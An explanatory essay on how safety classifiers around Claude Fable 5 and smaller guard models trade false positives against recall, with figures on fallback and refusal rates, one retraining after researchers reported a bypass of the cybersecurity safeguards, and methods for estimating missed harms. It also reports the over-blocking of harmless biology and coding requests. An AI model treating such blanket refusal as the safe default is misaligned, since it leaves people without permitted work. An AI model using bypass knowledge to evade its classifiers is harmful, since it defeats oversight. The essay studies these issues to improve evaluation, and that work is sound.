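Anthropic's posts about Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, describe several changes made to its classifiers after its release. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable fallback model. Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless so they would miss fewer harmful ones.

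How often users met a fallback depended on what they asked, so an average over all sessions is a poor guide to what a biologist would encounter. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic put the rate at under 5% of sessions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a rate of about 8% on a general set of test tasks and a refusal rate of nearly 100% on another tester's biology and cybersecurity questions.

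The first change followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a newly trained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure is recall on the technique the classifier was built to block, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a different one.

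Just over five weeks later, the company made a change in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the developers rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses it excludes, made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. This result fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that examples of harmless topics matter.

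However, the classifier had originally blocked almost all biology by design, so some of the drop in fallbacks comes from a decision to allow more. The number of fallbacks also doesn't measure recall. If five of every 100 original fallbacks were harmful requests, the 15 that remain after the update could include all five or none of them. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no rate.

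A policy change complicates a later figure in the same way. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the policy now allows users to look for software vulnerabilities with the model. A request that the old policy prohibited may be harmless under the new one, so the false positive rates before and after the change don't refer to the same set of texts.

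The correct label can change even when the policy does not. For Fable 5, Anthropic wanted to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not easily find. When a competitor releases a better model, some of those searches should become permissible, although their wording is the same. Training examples generated from the rule would then have outdated labels, a form of concept shift that more varied examples would not correct.

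### Training sources of smaller guard models

Developers of smaller guard models sometimes publish more detail about their data. *TWGuard* (2026) compares training sets with different proportions of harmful text for a guard model adapted to one local linguistic context. It reports a false positive rate of 0.2% with naturally unbalanced data, 0.9% with balanced and augmented data, and 1.7% with balanced data alone. Precision and recall stayed high in all three cases.

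Balanced training data tends to make a classifier flag more of everything, so some of the difference might disappear if the developers chose a separate threshold for each version. The lower rate with augmentation is encouraging, but comparing the versions at equal recall would show whether augmentation improved the classifier or only made it less likely to flag content.

The share of synthetic text in a training set can be hard to establish. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model trained on 464,092 examples, of which 5,300 (1.1%) contain text that its team generated with a language model. About 38,000 more came from other collections that label them as synthetic, with no record of what generated them. Together these make up about 9% of the data. The developers count machine-translated moderation examples as real. If the guard missed a kind of harm, it would be hard to tell whether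 the generators had failed to produce examples of it.

### Harms that nobody labels

User appeals and reviewers' checks of flagged posts can reveal wrongful blocks, but a missed harm usually looks like any other message in the logs. Reviewers can look for missed harms by labelling a random sample of unflagged messages, though the rarer the harm, the more messages they have to label to find it.

Suppose that 0.04% of prompts involve self-harm, as in OpenAI's sample. In every 100,000 prompts, a classifier with 90% recall would miss about four cases, and one with 50% recall would miss about 20. An operator would therefore need to label tens of thousands of prompts to distinguish a good classifier from a poor one. If a particular kind of case made up 2% of self-harm prompts, it would occur about once in 125,000 prompts. A sample of 100,000 would often contain no examples of it, and so would not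 reveal that a classifier missed them all.

Selecting unflagged texts with high scores reduces the work, but it could overlook whole kinds of harm, like those that MOOD's guard almost never caught. A second classifier trained on different data could find other candidates, as long as it doesn't miss the same kinds of harm.

Operators also decide which results to publish. A company can report fewer complaints about false alarms without publishing recall, or announce that it has blocked one attack without testing related ones. It may have good reasons to withhold details, because a list of missed attacks would help attackers, and because users' messages are private. But when a figure is missing, outsiders can't tell whether it was bad, never measured or too dangerous to release.

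Independent evaluators could avoid some of these problems by labelling a random sample inside the company and publishing only the rates and sample sizes. For harms too rare to appear in such a sample, they could insert known harmful texts into a copy of the traffic and count how many the classifier catches. This test would cover only the kinds of harm the evaluators thought to insert.
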